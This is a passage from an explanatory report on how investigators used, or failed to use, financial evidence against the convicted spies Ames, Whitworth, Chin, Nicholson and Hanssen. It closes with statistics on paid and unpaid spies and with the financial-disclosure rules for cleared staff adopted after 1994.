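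FBI headquarters believed that the unit's information did not meet the standard for an intensive investigation, but the Senate committee thought there had been ample evidence by October 1992. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General called the evidence from August compelling but circumstantial. The committee was probably right that there was enough evidence to open an investigation, which requires much less than a conviction. The match between deposits and meetings made it very likely that Chuvakhin was giving Ames money, but it couldn't show what Ames was giving Chuvakhin.

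FBI agents found that evidence once they could conduct searches and electronic surveillance. In June 1993 they discovered about 144 classified documents in Ames's office, most of them unrelated to his job. That autumn they recovered notes about secret meetings from his rubbish and found files on his home computer about dead drops, CIA sources and the payments he had received. They never caught him meeting a handler. When the CIA scheduled him to attend a conference in Moscow in February 1994, the FBI felt it couldn't postpone the trip again without alarming him, and agents arrested him on 21 February.

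### What the published totals count

Five different totals appear in accounts of the case, and they measure different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---:|---|
| $336,164 | Ames's take-home pay from April 1985 to November 1993 |
| $1,397,300 | The least the couple spent in the same period |
| $1,326,310 | Income that his salary and other known sources couldn't explain, as calculated by mid-1993 |
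| $1,538,685 | Wire transfers and cash deposits between 1985 and 1993, none of them from his salary |
| About $2.5 million | An estimate of what the KGB and its successor paid him |

Subtracting Ames's pay from the couple's spending leaves $1,061,136. The official figure for unexplained income is about $265,000 higher, probably because it also includes money he had saved.

The deposits exceed the unexplained income by about $212,000. The two figures may not cover exactly the same period, and they also measure different things. In the affidavit, the FBI said only that none of the $1,538,685 in deposits came from Ames's CIA salary. Some of it could have come from selling investments, which would add to his deposits without being new income. In June 1992, Ames complained to his handlers that he had been forced to sell some stock and a certificate of deposit to cover his expenses.

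The $1,538,685 total already includes much of the $950,000 that Ames paid into Credit Suisse while he was in Rome. He later wired that money to Virginia, as part of the roughly $1.05 million in transfers counted in the total.

If the estimate of $2.5 million is right, the analysis of Ames's finances found only a little over half of what he received. He probably spent some of the rest on property in Colombia and support for Rosario's family. The analysis also couldn't include money still in Moscow, which the Russians told him in November 1993 had reached $1.9 million. The missing money mattered little for identifying him, because the income investigators found was almost four times his take-home pay. It mattered more for the tax charge to which he also pleaded guilty, which covered more than $2.5 million of undeclared income.

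### Whether the money found him

The Senate committee concluded that "Ames's sudden affluence" had made him the focus of the investigation. This is true in that the colleague's tip was the first information to point directly to him, but the tip alone achieved very little. The CIA had explained away the same affluence in Rome and nearly did so again in 1991.

The Justice Department's reviewers put more weight on access. They found that Ames was one of only about 40 CIA employees who had known about the full range of lost cases. If the agencies had drawn up that list in 1987 or 1988 and checked each person for sudden wealth or unreported meetings with Soviets, he would have come under suspicion without any tip. The deposit slips and the FBI's records of his meetings already existed.

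The reviewers' argument is persuasive because the FBI members of the joint unit did put Ames on their lists based largely on his access. Of the 29 people on the list, the unit fully investigated only Ames's finances, because he was the only one already known to have unexplained wealth. That was an efficient way to find him, but it would have missed a spy on the same list who lived modestly. It also means that nobody knows how many of the other 28 had unexplained deposits.

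A Soviet officer who named Ames could have made this investigation unnecessary. From 1987 until the arrest, the CIA and FBI tried to recruit officers who might know how the KGB had found the sources, and were prepared to pay a high price. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says that the programme produced "relatively marginal results". The committee had to leave classified information out of its public report, and the CIA would want to keep a living source's contribution secret, so such a source may have helped. But the tip, the list of names and the comparison of dates are enough to explain how the investigators reached Ames.

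Obtaining Ames's bank records in 1989 would still have been too late for most of the people he betrayed. Within about 18 months of June 1985, the KGB had arrested many of the sources he identified that month. At least ten of the people he exposed were executed. But Ames kept his security clearance for more than four years between the tip and his arrest. In that time he served on a promotion panel that gave him the personnel records of a whole grade of CIA operations officers, and he held a post with access to data on virtually every American double agent operation.

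## Walker, Whitworth, Chin and Nicholson: money as proof in court

Ames pleaded guilty, so prosecutors never had to persuade a jury that his deposits were payment for secrets. Prosecutors had to prove a similar link in the 1986 trials of Jerry Whitworth, a retired Navy radioman, and Larry Wu-tai Chin, a retired CIA translator. In both cases the FBI already knew about the spying from other people, and evidence of the money helped convict the two men. In 1996 the FBI used financial records earlier in the process, to justify arresting Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer.

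### The Walker ring's cash

John Walker, another Navy radioman, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1968. The most valuable were probably the daily keys used to set up the Navy's cipher machines. In September 1974 he recruited Whitworth, a friend from the Navy's radio school in San Diego who had recently left the service. Whitworth agreed to rejoin, photograph secret material and pass it to Walker for half the proceeds. After Walker retired from the Navy in 1976, he worked only as a go-between, delivering the material to the Soviets about twice a year and bringing back cash.

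*United States of America v. Jerry Alfred Whitworth* (1988), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lists what Walker said he paid his friend Whitworth.

| When Whitworth delivered | Where he got the material | Payment |
|---|---|---:|
| February 1975 | Nothing yet; an advance | $4,000 |
| April 1976 | Communications station on Diego Garcia | $18,000 |
| August 1976 to July 1978 | Aircraft carrier *Constellation* | $76,000 |
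| September 1978 to August 1979 | Supply ship *Niagara Falls* | $24,000 |
| January 1980 to September 1982 | Naval air station at Alameda, California | $210,000 |
| June 1983 to April 1984 | Aircraft carrier *Enterprise* | 0 |
| **Total** | | **$332,000** |

The Alameda figure includes $100,000 in back pay for the *Niagara Falls* and $10,000 for the van in which Whitworth photographed documents in the station's car park. If Walker split the proceeds equally, the Soviets paid about $660,000 for Whitworth's material, plus whatever they paid Walker for the secrets he stole himself.

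Walker collected the cash at dead drops and at meetings with his handlers. He also met them abroad, for example in Vienna in February 1984. Whitworth later wrote that the Soviets sometimes accepted material overseas but always handed over the money in the United States. Walker was probably his only source for this. If true, the arrangement spared Walker the risk of carrying large sums through customs.

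The FBI caught Walker because his former wife, Barbara, reported him in November 1984, not because of his spending. She had known about the spying since shortly after it began, and their daughter Laura supported her account. Agents tapped Walker's telephone, learned that he had planned a trip for 19 May 1985, and followed him that day as he drove around rural Maryland for hours. He left a package near a utility pole. It contained Navy documents that his son Michael had stolen, two letters from Whitworth and a letter to a Soviet handler. The FBI arrested Walker at a motel early the next morning.

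Walker had expected to pick up a large amount of cash in return, including money for Whitworth. Agents saw a Soviet diplomat, Aleksey Tkachenko, near the site, but he apparently noticed the surveillance and left no package. The FBI therefore caught Walker delivering secrets but did not see anyone pay for them. Prosecutors relied on Walker to prove the earlier payments. He made a plea agreement in October 1985 and testified against Whitworth.

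### Whitworth's receipts

Walker was a poor witness. He had spied for 17 years, recruited his brother, his son and his best friend, and made a deal with the prosecutors. Whitworth's lawyers cross-examined him for four days, and the Ninth Circuit later said that the jury had "ample opportunity to despise Walker". His account of 23 meetings and $332,000 needed support from people with no reason to lie.

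Tax investigators found more than 50 witnesses, mostly shop clerks and employees of investment firms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Spy Trial Focuses In on Money* (1986), they helped show that Whitworth had spent at least $138,465 more than he and his wife lawfully earned between 1979 and 1984. He was careful to pay in cash, often with $50 notes, but he kept the receipts in his mobile home. Investigators also found records of 42 bank accounts and 44 credit card accounts.

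His savings were almost as revealing as his purchases. Of the $105,342 he earned in those six years, he left all but $4,355 in savings accounts. A family can't live on $4,355 for six years, so the savings alone were strong evidence that he had another source of cash.

The $138,465 is much less than $332,000, partly because it covers only the period from 1979 onwards. Walker said he paid Whitworth between $210,000 and $234,000 in that period, so the investigators had traced roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of it. The $332,000 total depends on Walker's memory, because nobody reconstructed it from financial records. The jury still had good reason to believe it after hearing where so much of the later money went.

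Little of this spending would have been obvious to a colleague. Whitworth bought a $20,000 computer system, a $954 cockatoo, opera boxes and meals in expensive San Francisco restaurants. But he lived in a trailer park in Davis, California, and, according to *Whitworth Receives 365 Years for Spying*, was unemployed when the FBI arrested him. He subscribed to the financial press and told friends he was a successful investor. Tax investigators testified that he had lost nearly $30,000 on his investments, so they could rule these out as the source of his money.

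They also had to show that Whitworth had deliberately misled the tax authorities. Part of their evidence was a message he taped in May 1985, advising a friend to spend money in cash and not tell the IRS. If the agency ever found out about his own spending, he said, "It just means I'd have to do some explaining." Prosecutors played the tape to the jury.

Friends' impressions of Whitworth's wealth were less reliable than the receipts. A friend in Honolulu told the FBI that Whitworth "seemed to have plenty of money" and a sailboat with the latest gadgets, and the bureau included this in its applications for search warrants. Whitworth said he had never owned a sailboat. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide who was right, because the warrants had ample support without the friend's statement. For example, two informants said Walker had told them about an associate named "Wentworth".

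The trial judge had decided that prosecutors must prove Whitworth meant to help the Soviet Union, but they couldn't use the money to show who had paid him. Whitworth's defence was that he didn't know the material was going to the Soviet Union. Walker testified that he had told Whitworth the buyers were allied countries such as Israel, or private publishers such as *Jane's Fighting Ships*.

Prosecutors proved that Whitworth knew the information was going to the USSR by using four anonymous letters, signed "RUS", that the FBI had received in 1984. The writer offered to expose a spy ring in return for immunity and said he had learned where the information was going. In his closing argument, Whitworth's lawyer conceded that Whitworth had written the letters.

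The Soviets' refusal to pay Whitworth had helped to identify him as the author of the letters. His photographs from the *Enterprise* were out of focus, so he took them again, but in April 1984 Walker told him that the Soviets still wouldn't pay. The first letter followed three weeks later. The appeals court cited this timing as part of the evidence connecting him to the letters, along with their postmarks, which matched his movements.

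The prosecution called 135 witnesses over more than ten weeks. The defence planned to finish after three days and ten witnesses, without calling Whitworth. His lawyers admitted that he had no defence to the tax charges, according to the Associated Press' *Whitworth's Lawyers to Rest Case*. On 24 July 1986 the jury convicted him on seven espionage counts, four counts of filing false tax returns and one of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The judge sentenced him to 365 years in prison.

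### What tax charges add

To prove espionage, prosecutors may have to tell a jury what the defendant sold and why it was important, which can reveal more secrets. In *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) studied 150 publicly known cases for the Defense Department. They note that the government has identified other spies without prosecuting them, often to keep information out of open court, and that it is impossible to know how many. They attribute part of a threefold rise in public cases in the 1980s to new laws, including the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets judges decide before trial how to handle secret material.

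A tax charge largely avoids the problem. To convict someone of filing a false return, prosecutors must show that the person signed it without believing it was true. They can do this with pay records, bank statements and receipts, none of which is classified. The defendant also has little reason to demand secret files, because the contents of the stolen documents are irrelevant to whether the defendant declared the income.

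If the jury had believed that Whitworth thought he was working for Israel, it would have had to acquit him of espionage as charged. It could still have convicted him on the tax counts, which didn't depend on who had paid him.

Whitworth asked the court to try the tax charges separately, saying he wanted to testify about the alleged spying but remain silent about his taxes, which is difficult when one jury hears both cases. The judge refused. The money was the same in both sets of charges, as Whitworth had acknowledged, and he had hidden it from the IRS largely because he couldn't reveal how he had earned it. The Ninth Circuit agreed and saw no conflict between his defence and answering questions about undeclared cash. If he had testified, he would have had to admit receiving tens of thousands of dollars from Walker and explain why he thought a friendly government was paying it.

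This arrangement helps prosecutors, but it risks some unfairness. Jurors who have spent two and a half weeks hearing about purchases such as lingerie and a cockatoo may find it easier to believe that the defendant is a traitor. The evidence against Whitworth was strong enough that any such effect probably made no difference.

Tax counts are a weak substitute for espionage counts because the penalties are much lower. The judge gave Whitworth 180 years for each espionage count, but only three for each of the four false returns and five for the conspiracy to defraud. The sentences for the false returns and the conspiracy add up to 17 years at most. The appeals court also reduced his fines. The judge had imposed $100,000 for each false return, but Congress had raised the maximum from $5,000 only in September 1982, after Whitworth had filed two of them, the amended returns for 1979 and 1980. His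 total fine fell from $410,000 to no more than $220,000.

Tax charges are also no use against unpaid spies, who were already common in Fischer's figures. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, found that 68 per cent of 67 people who had begun committing espionage-related offences since 1990 received no payment.

### Chin's accounts in Hong Kong

Chin translated and analysed documents for the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a CIA division that monitored foreign news media. The FBI arrested him in November 1985. In the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Defector Reportedly Named Spy* (1986), an unnamed official said that Yu Zhensan, a senior Chinese intelligence officer, had given Chin away and then defected. The official said the tip came in the autumn of 1985. But the investigation had begun around December 1983, so if Yu was the source, he had probably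 been passing information to the Americans while still in China.

FBI agents used what they knew to get Chin to talk. The Washington Post's Murphy (1986), in *Chin's Motives Debated at Spy Trial's Opening*, reported an agent's testimony that Chin was stunned by how much the bureau knew about his trips to Hong Kong and Beijing. Chin guessed that his handler, Ou Qiming, had talked. Over six hours, he told the agents that he had been passing information to China since 1949 and had received about $140,000 for it.

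The first charges against him depended on those statements, and his lawyer tried to have the court exclude them. Prosecutors then obtained a new indictment that also drew on Hong Kong bank records. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Accused Spy Chin Faces New Charges*, the records showed deposits of more than $192,000 in gold, American dollars and Hong Kong currency between December 1978 and June 1983, $50,000 more than the original charges had alleged. With the bank records, prosecutors could prove Chin had the money even if the jury never heard what he had told the FBI.

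The records covered less than five years of Chin's career, which had lasted more than 30. Prosecutors had to rely on other evidence for his earlier payments. Chin said he had no contact with Ou between 1967 and 1976 because Ou was in a Chinese prison.

The indictment included six counts of filing false tax returns and five of failing to report foreign bank accounts. The account charges were probably the simplest to prove, because American law required Chin to disclose the accounts whether the money came from Chinese intelligence, gambling or a relative. Those five counts carried fines of up to $2.5 million, about 13 times the deposits.

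This mattered because Chin's finances in America were hard to interpret. *Spy Larry Chin Dies in Apparent Suicide*, published in the Washington Post in February 1986, reported that he owned 16 condominiums and seven houses, together worth more than $700,000. A colleague who knew of them might well have suspected a secret income. But most had mortgages, and his son said selling the properties would leave less than $100,000 after debts. By the net worth method, Chin had much less wealth than the total value of his properties.

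He also gambled heavily. Murphy (1986) reported in *IRS to Charge Chin Estate $200,000 in Taxes, No Fines* that a tax investigator testified Chin had paid casinos $96,700 for gambling debts between 1976 and 1982. Prosecutors suggested that he sold secrets to cover such debts. But according to his son, the IRS later included unreported gambling income when it calculated Chin's tax bill. Gambling could therefore explain both why Chin needed money and where some of it came from. An investigator who had only his American accounts and casino records would have struggled to separate winnings from payments by China.

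Trial testimony put the Chinese payments at about $180,000, below the $192,000 in deposits and above the $140,000 Chin had admitted. The figures could differ because other money went into the accounts, or because Chin, by then an old man, poorly remembered payments spread over three decades.

Chin's lawyers admitted that he had given China documents and accepted money for them, but argued that he had wanted to end the hostility between the United States and China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chin's Lawyers Admit He Gave Secrets*, they said he had told Beijing about President Nixon's secret plans for better relations, and had taken the money as part of the same effort because without it "he would have had no credibility". Prosecutors responded by pointing to a payment of at least $40,000 that he received in July 1981, two weeks after the CIA had given him a medal for his career.

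The defence had some logic, since an intelligence service may well distrust a source who wants nothing, and accepting money doesn't prove that money was the motive. But the espionage law also covers someone who has reason to believe that the information will help a foreign country, and Chin's stated aim was to help one faction of the Chinese government. His motive was even less relevant to the tax and bank account charges, because he had to declare the income whatever his reason for spying.

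On 7 February 1986 the jury convicted Chin on all 17 counts reported at the time, which covered espionage, conspiracy, tax evasion and the unreported accounts. He killed himself in jail two weeks later, before he could be sentenced. Criminal fines apply only to a living person, so the government could no longer collect them. They could have reached $3.3 million. His estate still owed his unpaid taxes. The IRS calculated that he owed about $137,000 in tax and penalties for 1978 to 1984, and interest brought his estate's bill to about $200,000.

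### Nicholson's trips

Harold Nicholson was the CIA's deputy chief of station in Kuala Lumpur before he returned to Virginia in 1994 to train new officers. He took three routine polygraph tests in October and December 1995. A computer analysis of the October results gave a 0.97 probability of deception on two questions about hidden contact with a foreign intelligence service. The FBI then compared his travel with his finances and repeatedly found unexplained money around the time of his foreign trips.

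The Justice Department, CIA and FBI (1996) announced Nicholson's arrest that November and released the FBI's affidavit, which set out the comparison. By then he was earning about $73,000 a year, his highest CIA salary.

| Meeting or trip | Money the FBI could not trace to lawful income |
|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, last reported meeting with a Russian officer on 29 June 1994 | $12,000 wired to his credit union the next day |
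| Asia, December 1994 | $28,019 in a wire transfer, card payments and a loan repayment |
| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, June 1995 | $23,815 in 12 deposits and payments |
| Thailand, December 1995 | $26,900 according to the affidavit, though the 11 deposits it lists add up to $21,500 |
| Singapore, June 1996 | About $20,000, plus $12,378 in cash for his son's car |

Any one of these entries might have had an innocent explanation. The Los Angeles Times (1996) noted that the first wire transfer came two months before the final order in Nicholson's divorce, when many people move money around. But Nicholson repeatedly returned from Asia with money to spare, although a two-week trip there would normally leave a traveller with less.

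The announcement described "$120,000 in unexplained deposits", roughly the table's total. But nearly half of the itemised money never went into a deposit account, so a search for large deposits alone would have missed it. Nicholson used that money to pay off credit cards and a loan, settle hotel bills, and buy gold coins and the car.

He also made at least one payment large enough to require a currency transaction report, though the affidavit doesn't mention one. On 31 December 1994, the day after he returned from Malaysia, he paid off debts at his credit union in Oregon with $13,000 in $100 bills.

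Nicholson had helped to rule out innocent explanations. In 1995 he signed a financial statement for the CIA that listed no outside business or income that could account for the money. His tax returns for 1994 and 1995 didn't appear to declare it either. Whitworth could pose as an investor, but if Nicholson had claimed to have a profitable sideline, he would have had to explain why he left it off the statement.

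The strongest financial evidence against Nicholson came from a meeting the FBI watched in Singapore. On the evening of 27 June 1996, he put his camera bag in the boot of a car registered to the Russian embassy and got into the back seat. He had no permission for the meeting and never reported it. The next morning he paid $8,300 in cash at an American Express office. For his earlier trips, investigators could only infer from the dates of travel that he had met someone.

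The FBI still needed evidence of what the Russians had bought. Agents recovered secret CIA files from Nicholson's laptop, including details of an officer due to be posted to Moscow. In November 1996 surveillance, possibly by hidden camera, caught him photographing documents under his desk. They arrested him at Dulles airport on 16 November as he was about to leave on a trip to Zurich.

At a bail hearing soon afterwards, prosecutors revealed that he also had $61,000 in a Swiss bank account that he hadn't reported on his disclosure forms, according to the Associated Press' *Suspected Russian Spy Denied Bail*. If that money was separate from the $120,000, the comparison of trips and deposits had missed about a third of what he had hidden. His lawyers said he would plead innocent, but he changed his plea to guilty in 1997, so no jury examined the FBI's figures, including the $5,400 discrepancy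 in the Thailand total.

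## Robert Hanssen and spies whose money did not show

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001. He received more than $600,000, about five times the unexplained money the FBI had counted for Nicholson. He deposited much of it in a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. Yet the bureau didn't investigate him until late 2000, and it identified him from Russian intelligence files, not his finances.

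FBI case agent Stefan Pluta listed each payment to Robert Hanssen in his *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* (2001). *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, examined why the bureau had missed Hanssen for so long.

### Cash, diamonds and an account in Moscow

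Hanssen first worked for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, which paid him at least $21,000. He stopped in 1981, after his wife Bonnie found him reading a GRU message in their basement. He later said that he had confessed to a priest, who suggested giving the money to charity, and that he had made several donations of $1,000.

In October 1985 Hanssen wrote anonymously to the KGB. For the next six years the two sides exchanged packages at dead drops, mostly under footbridges in the parks of northern Virginia. He stopped again in December 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, and returned in 1999 to work for the SVR, the KGB's Russian successor.

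| Year | Cash he collected | Diamonds | Credited to him in Moscow |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1985 | $50,000 | | |
| 1986 | $10,000 | | |
| 1987 | $30,000 | | $100,000 |
| 1988 | $85,000 | Two, worth $42,468 | $50,000 |
| 1989 | $171,000 | One, worth $11,700 | $50,000 |
| 1990 | $115,000 | | |
| 1991 | $76,000 | | |
| 1999 | $50,000 | | |
| **Total** | **$587,000** | | **$200,000** |

Hanssen returned two of the three diamonds for cash. The one he kept was worth $17,748, which brings the total to about $605,000, consistent with Pluta's figure of "over $600,000". When Hanssen pleaded guilty in July 2001, RFE/RL (2001) reported that prosecutors put his pay at $1.4 million. That figure probably includes the roughly $800,000 that the SVR said it was holding for him in Moscow.

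The $800,000 is hard to reconcile with the deposits. The KGB had promised interest of 6 to 7 per cent, but even at 7 per cent the three deposits that Pluta listed would have grown to only about $430,000 by late 1999. There may have been other deposits, but Hanssen doubted that the money existed. He told the SVR in 2000 that it was put away for him only "in some vague accounting sense", and that American services did the same with their sources. If he was right, some of the $1.9 million that the Russians said they were keeping for Ames may also have existed only on paper.

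### More cash than he could use

Hanssen knew how investigators look for hidden money. He was a certified public accountant and had worked in the financial section of a Chicago police inspection unit and on an FBI white-collar crime squad. In November 1985, a few days after collecting his first $50,000, he told the KGB that he had little use for more than $100,000. He wrote that he could not "spend it, store it or invest it easily" without setting off warnings about drug money. He asked for diamonds instead, as security for his children.

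The KGB bought some diamonds and asked Hanssen how he would account for them. He said he would claim they came from his grandmother. But the diamonds can't have been much easier to use than cash, because he handed two of them back in May 1989. He then suggested a Swiss account and bonds, but the KGB refused. He raised Switzerland again in 2000, but the SVR thought it very risky to send money through Zurich because it could no longer hide where the money came from.

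Hanssen and his handlers never found a better payment method than leaving banknotes in a park. Once he had collected the cash, the risk was his. In 1999 the SVR told him that it was now up to him to find "a secure explanation" for $50,000. In one of his last letters, he wrote that repeated cash deposits were dangerous because they were difficult to explain, but that he still welcomed cash.

Hanssen also worried that the money could be traced from the KGB's side. In 1986 he learned that FBI officers had asked a Soviet defector whether he knew Viktor Cherkashin, the KGB officer in Washington Hanssen had first written to. Hanssen wondered whether the Americans could monitor KGB funds and had noticed Cherkashin receiving a large sum for a source. He knew of no such ability, and nothing in Pluta's account suggests that the FBI had one.

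### The signs that existed

Hanssen hid cash at home in a gym bag, which at times held $100,000. He spent some of the money on cars, a house extension, private schools for his children and a loan to his brother-in-law. He spent most extravagantly on a stripper with whom he had a year-long relationship from late 1989. He bought her a Mercedes and jewels, gave her an American Express card, and paid for her to accompany him on an official trip to Hong Kong.

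Hanssen's colleagues saw little sign of the money. They knew him as a devout Catholic with six children, and he didn't spend ostentatiously, unlike Ames, who drove Jaguars. When Hanssen had to explain his spending, he invented stories about family wealth and successful investments.

In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, heard that Bonnie Hanssen had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in her husband's dresser drawer. Wauck, an FBI agent in Chicago, reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor there. The $5,000 was just over 1 per cent of the $421,000 in cash that Hanssen had collected from the KGB by then.

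The supervisor dismissed the report. He and Wauck later remembered their conversation very differently, but the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General believed Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. The FBI had no rule requiring the supervisor to pass the information on, and no central office to receive it. Finding $5,000 in a drawer proves very little by itself, but the obvious next step was to look for bank accounts, and Hanssen had one in his own name a short walk from his office.

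Bank reports to the Treasury might also have helped, unless Hanssen split his deposits as Ames usually did. Of the 22 cash packages Hanssen collected between 1985 and 1991, 17 were large enough to require a currency transaction report if he deposited them whole.

### Why nobody looked

Investigators had exposed Ames by comparing his deposits with his meetings, but Hanssen refused to meet his handlers or tell them who he was. His first parcel of documents reached the home of a KGB officer, Viktor Degtyar, on 15 October 1985. The next day, FBI surveillance staff saw Degtyar carrying a large black canvas bag into the Soviet embassy, which he didn't usually do, but nothing about the bag pointed to Hanssen.

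Investigators also lacked a list of suspects. After learning in late 1986 that the KGB had arrested two of its most important Soviet sources, the FBI formed a six-person team to find out how. The FBI's document controls were so poor that the team couldn't establish which employees had known about the two men, so it investigated no FBI employees. The joint unit that caught Ames listed CIA employees but no FBI employees in its final report. Later in the 1990s, the FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer.

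Routine checks did little to make up for this. In 25 years Hanssen never had to take a polygraph test or fill in a financial disclosure form, and he had only one background reinvestigation, in 1996. The people who did these reviews had no access to credit reports and didn't interview the employee. The FBI later conceded that his review had raised several warning signs that nobody resolved.

By 1996, Hanssen's finances would have confused an investigator anyway. His mother gave him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s, so his story about family money had become partly true. He also had large debts, and by 1999 his finances were the worst they had ever been. Someone who looked only at those years would have found a man living beyond his means with help from his mother. To find the KGB's money, they would have needed bank records from before 1992.

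Hanssen told the reviewers that proper financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other security measure. This is only a convicted spy's guess, and he might have lied on the form. But investigators would then have had a signed statement to check against his bank account, as they did with Nicholson.

### The Russian file

In late 2000 the FBI obtained evidence from inside Russian intelligence about a source the KGB called "B". The evidence included KGB and SVR files, correspondence, a recording of a 1986 telephone call and a plastic bag in which "B" had wrapped a package. An examiner found two of Hanssen's fingerprints on the bag, and two FBI analysts who had worked with him recognised his voice on the recording.

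Pluta didn't say how the bureau got this material. A Wikipedia article, *Robert Hanssen*, reports that the FBI paid a KGB agent $7 million for it. If that is correct, the FBI paid nearly 12 times as much to identify Hanssen as the Russians had given him in cash and diamonds since 1985.

Pluta set out eight kinds of evidence that "B" was Hanssen, such as his searches of FBI computers and the short distance from his homes to the dead drops. None of the eight relied on unexplained deposits. The FBI could have compared the KGB's record of payment dates and amounts with his savings account, but it no longer needed the comparison to identify him.

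Agents found one payment before Hanssen could collect it. On 12 February 2001, they discovered $50,000 in used $100 bills at a dead drop in Virginia. They examined the package and put it back. Six days later they arrested him after he left documents at a different site.

Prosecutors also cited the money in the *Hanssen detention proffer* to argue for keeping him in jail. They argued that he might flee because he had $800,000 waiting in Moscow and was carrying his passport and a statement for a Swiss bank account. The Swiss account was weaker evidence of payment than it sounds, since the reviewers listed it among the spy paraphernalia he had acquired out of a fascination with espionage.

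### Spies with little to spend

Hanssen's spying left money that investigators could find, but Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba out of conviction and took almost no pay. Even with complete bank records, the net worth method can't detect a spy like this because there is no hidden income to calculate.

Some of the CIA's Soviet sources would have been equally hard for the KGB to find this way. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, accepted little from the agency. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer in Moscow, asked for large sums. Unlike Montes's case, his involved a large payment, but he could spend little of it there, so most of it never became possessions that a neighbour could see.

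Hanssen knew that Soviet officers who took cash home ran a greater risk. When he betrayed three KGB officers who were working for the Americans, he suggested that the KGB look into their money. He wrote that the officers had received more than they could have skimmed from funds meant for their own sources. One of them went home on leave with banknotes sewn into the base of a bag. Once someone had named an officer, financial evidence could help the KGB confirm that he was spying for the United States.

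### How many spies the method could catch

Fischer's figures for 1945 to 1998 suggested that nearly half of American spies received nothing and only ten or twelve received $100,000 or more. A separate series of Defense Department studies, all based on one database, covers a longer period. The first study, in 1992, included 117 Americans, and later editions included 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 and 209 in 2017.

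The 2008 study covered 1947 to 2007. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, quoted its finding that 80 per cent of spies since 1990 had received no payment, and that apparently none had been paid since 2000. The second claim is out of date, because later cases include insiders who took money. It was also weak at the time, since it rested on at most seven years of cases, and a well-paid spy who had started in 2003 could easily still have been undetected.

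Herbig extended the data to 2015 and sorted people by the year they began. Her payment figures cover 172 of the 209:

| Began spying | Payment known | Nothing | Under $10,000 | $10,000 to $99,999 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1947–1979 | 54 | 19 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 1980–1989 | 68 | 41 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| 1990–2015 | 50 | 34 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| **Total** | **172** | **94** | **28** | **32** | **18** |

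Of the 50 recent spies whose payment is known, 34 (68 per cent) received nothing. Nobody has established from public sources what another 17 who began after 1990 received, so the true share could be anywhere from 51 to 76 per cent. The drop from the earlier figure of 80 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that sponsors became more generous, because the newer study added people and included more offences, such as leaks and breaches of export controls.

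The sums are sometimes doubtful. Herbig counts Larry Chin among four spies who made at least $1 million, although testimony at his trial put the Chinese payments at about $180,000. Either figure puts him in the top group, so the difference doesn't affect the totals above.

Only 50 of the 172, or 29 per cent, received $10,000 or more. A financial search could have found few of the others, and it would have missed some of the 50, especially if the money arrived in small amounts over several years. The 18 who received at least $100,000, about one in ten of the total, are more realistic targets.

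The number caught through their money is probably smaller still. Herbig recorded 258 known methods of detection, sometimes several for one person. About three-fifths were surveillance or tips. She listed financial analysis under "other" methods and described it as analysis of someone already under suspicion. Some tips may have begun with money, as the one about Ames did. Officials also keep many details of detection secret, and Herbig warns that what they release may be vague or even doctored.

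A search for money that can find only one spy in ten may still be worth using, because sponsors tend to pay most for the most valuable secrets. The highest-paid spies include Ames and John Walker, who did exceptional damage. But pay is only loosely related to damage, and such a search would not catch someone like Montes.

### The spies missing from the data

All these studies include only people whose spying became publicly known, so the share of paid spies among them may be higher or lower than the share among all spies.

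Suppose there are 100 spies, half of them paid. If spending exposes people, the authorities might catch 30 of the paid spies and only 10 of the unpaid ones. A researcher studying those caught would conclude that 75 per cent of spies are paid, when the real figure is 50 per cent. But if most unpaid spies are amateurs who walk into FBI traps, the authorities might catch 30 of the unpaid spies and only 10 of the paid professionals, and the researcher would conclude that 25 per cent are paid.

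There is some evidence of the second effect. Of the 94 unpaid people in Herbig's data, the authorities intercepted 46 before they had passed any information. Excluding them, 78 of the remaining 126 people (62 per cent) received some payment. Undetected spies are probably more like these 126, since they were not stopped at the first attempt either. But another 24 of the unpaid acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and didn't seek money. If people like them are harder to catch, the undetected spies could include many who were never paid.

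Hanssen's absence from early data on spies shows how much a single omission can matter. When the first Defense Department study appeared in 1992, he and Ames had both been taking large payments for years, and neither had been identified. Fischer's figures stop in 1998. Hanssen had collected more than half a million dollars by then, but he couldn't have appeared among the ten or twelve best-paid spies because nobody yet knew he was a spy.

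## Financial checks on cleared staff after Ames

Ames's arrest in February 1994 prompted senators to introduce six counterintelligence bills. By October, Congress had passed a law giving investigators easier access to the finances of people with security clearances. According to the Senate report *Committee Activities of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1995), the main provisions became part of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995. President Clinton implemented them in August 1995 through Executive Order 12968. Computers now check the records of several million people for signs of trouble, but credit reports, a main source for these checks, show debt much more clearly than hidden wealth.

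### Who consents and when investigators can look

Anyone with access to classified information must agree in writing to let investigators see their financial records, credit reports and foreign travel records. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) applies this rule to civil servants, members of the armed forces and contractors' employees, but not to the President or Vice President. The consent lasts while the person has access and for three years afterwards.

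An agency with this consent still needs a reason to ask a bank for someone's records. The U.S. Code's *Requests by authorized investigative agencies*, the current version of the 1994 power, lists three reasons, any one of which is enough. Each would have allowed a request about Ames at a different time.

| Reason for the request | When it would have covered Ames |
|---|---|
| Credible grounds to believe that the person may be giving secrets to a foreign power | Perhaps only in August 1992, and that evidence came from his bank records |
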